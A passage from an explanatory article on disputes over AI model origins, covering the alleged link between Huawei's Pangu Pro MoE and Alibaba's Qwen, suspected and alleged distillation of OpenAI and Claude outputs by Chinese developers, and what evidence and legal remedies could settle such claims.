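The figure is much weaker evidence than the bamboo slips because it shows a trend across layers, and similar designs and training recipes can produce similar trends. The spectral fingerprint in the previous section, a related method, wrongly matched some unrelated pairs. Comparing the weights one by one is difficult because Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Qwen 2.5 14B is not. Shared errors on rare inputs, or Huawei's training records, would be far more informative. The accusers also chose both the measurement and the comparison models, so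 a judge would want to see the method tested on many unrelated pairs first.

Alibaba had released that version of Qwen under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify and sell it if they keep the notices, so if HonestAGI was right, Huawei's offence would have been hiding its model's origin. That would still have mattered a good deal to Huawei, because it presented Pangu as proof that its chips could train a strong model without American hardware.

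### Distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had just unsettled the stock market. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence. Outsiders had noticed that an earlier DeepSeek model sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but that is poor evidence, because any model trained on web pages may pick up the phrase from the many ChatGPT answers posted there.

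DeepSeek gave essentially this explanation in material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it hadn't deliberately distilled those models. Either accidental or deliberate training on such answers could produce a model that sounds like ChatGPT. To tell which happened, OpenAI would have to show from its own logs that DeepSeek's staff had collected answers in bulk.

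In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and other signs of shared infrastructure. News reports at the time included no reply from the companies.

Logs like these can show who asked the questions, if the attribution is right, but not what happened to the answers, which a company might use to test its own model rather than train it. Outsiders also have to trust the accuser, who keeps the records and chooses what to release. An output watermark could provide evidence of training, because it leaves a trace in a model trained on marked text. Anthropic did not present such a trace in February, months before it began marking Claude's text widely. If it found one today, it would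 still need logs to show that the text came from its service and not from the web.

It's also unclear what a court could do with good evidence of distillation. OpenAI's terms give customers any rights it has in the answers, so it has little basis for a copyright claim over them. It could sue for breach of contract, but only against the account holders, who may be intermediaries in another country. Chinese unfair competition law might be the most promising route, because judges in Beijing ruled against Yiruike, which had saved itself the cost of training a model. But that ruling may not extend to distillation, because Yiruike had copied Douyin's parameters and a distilled model has its own weights.
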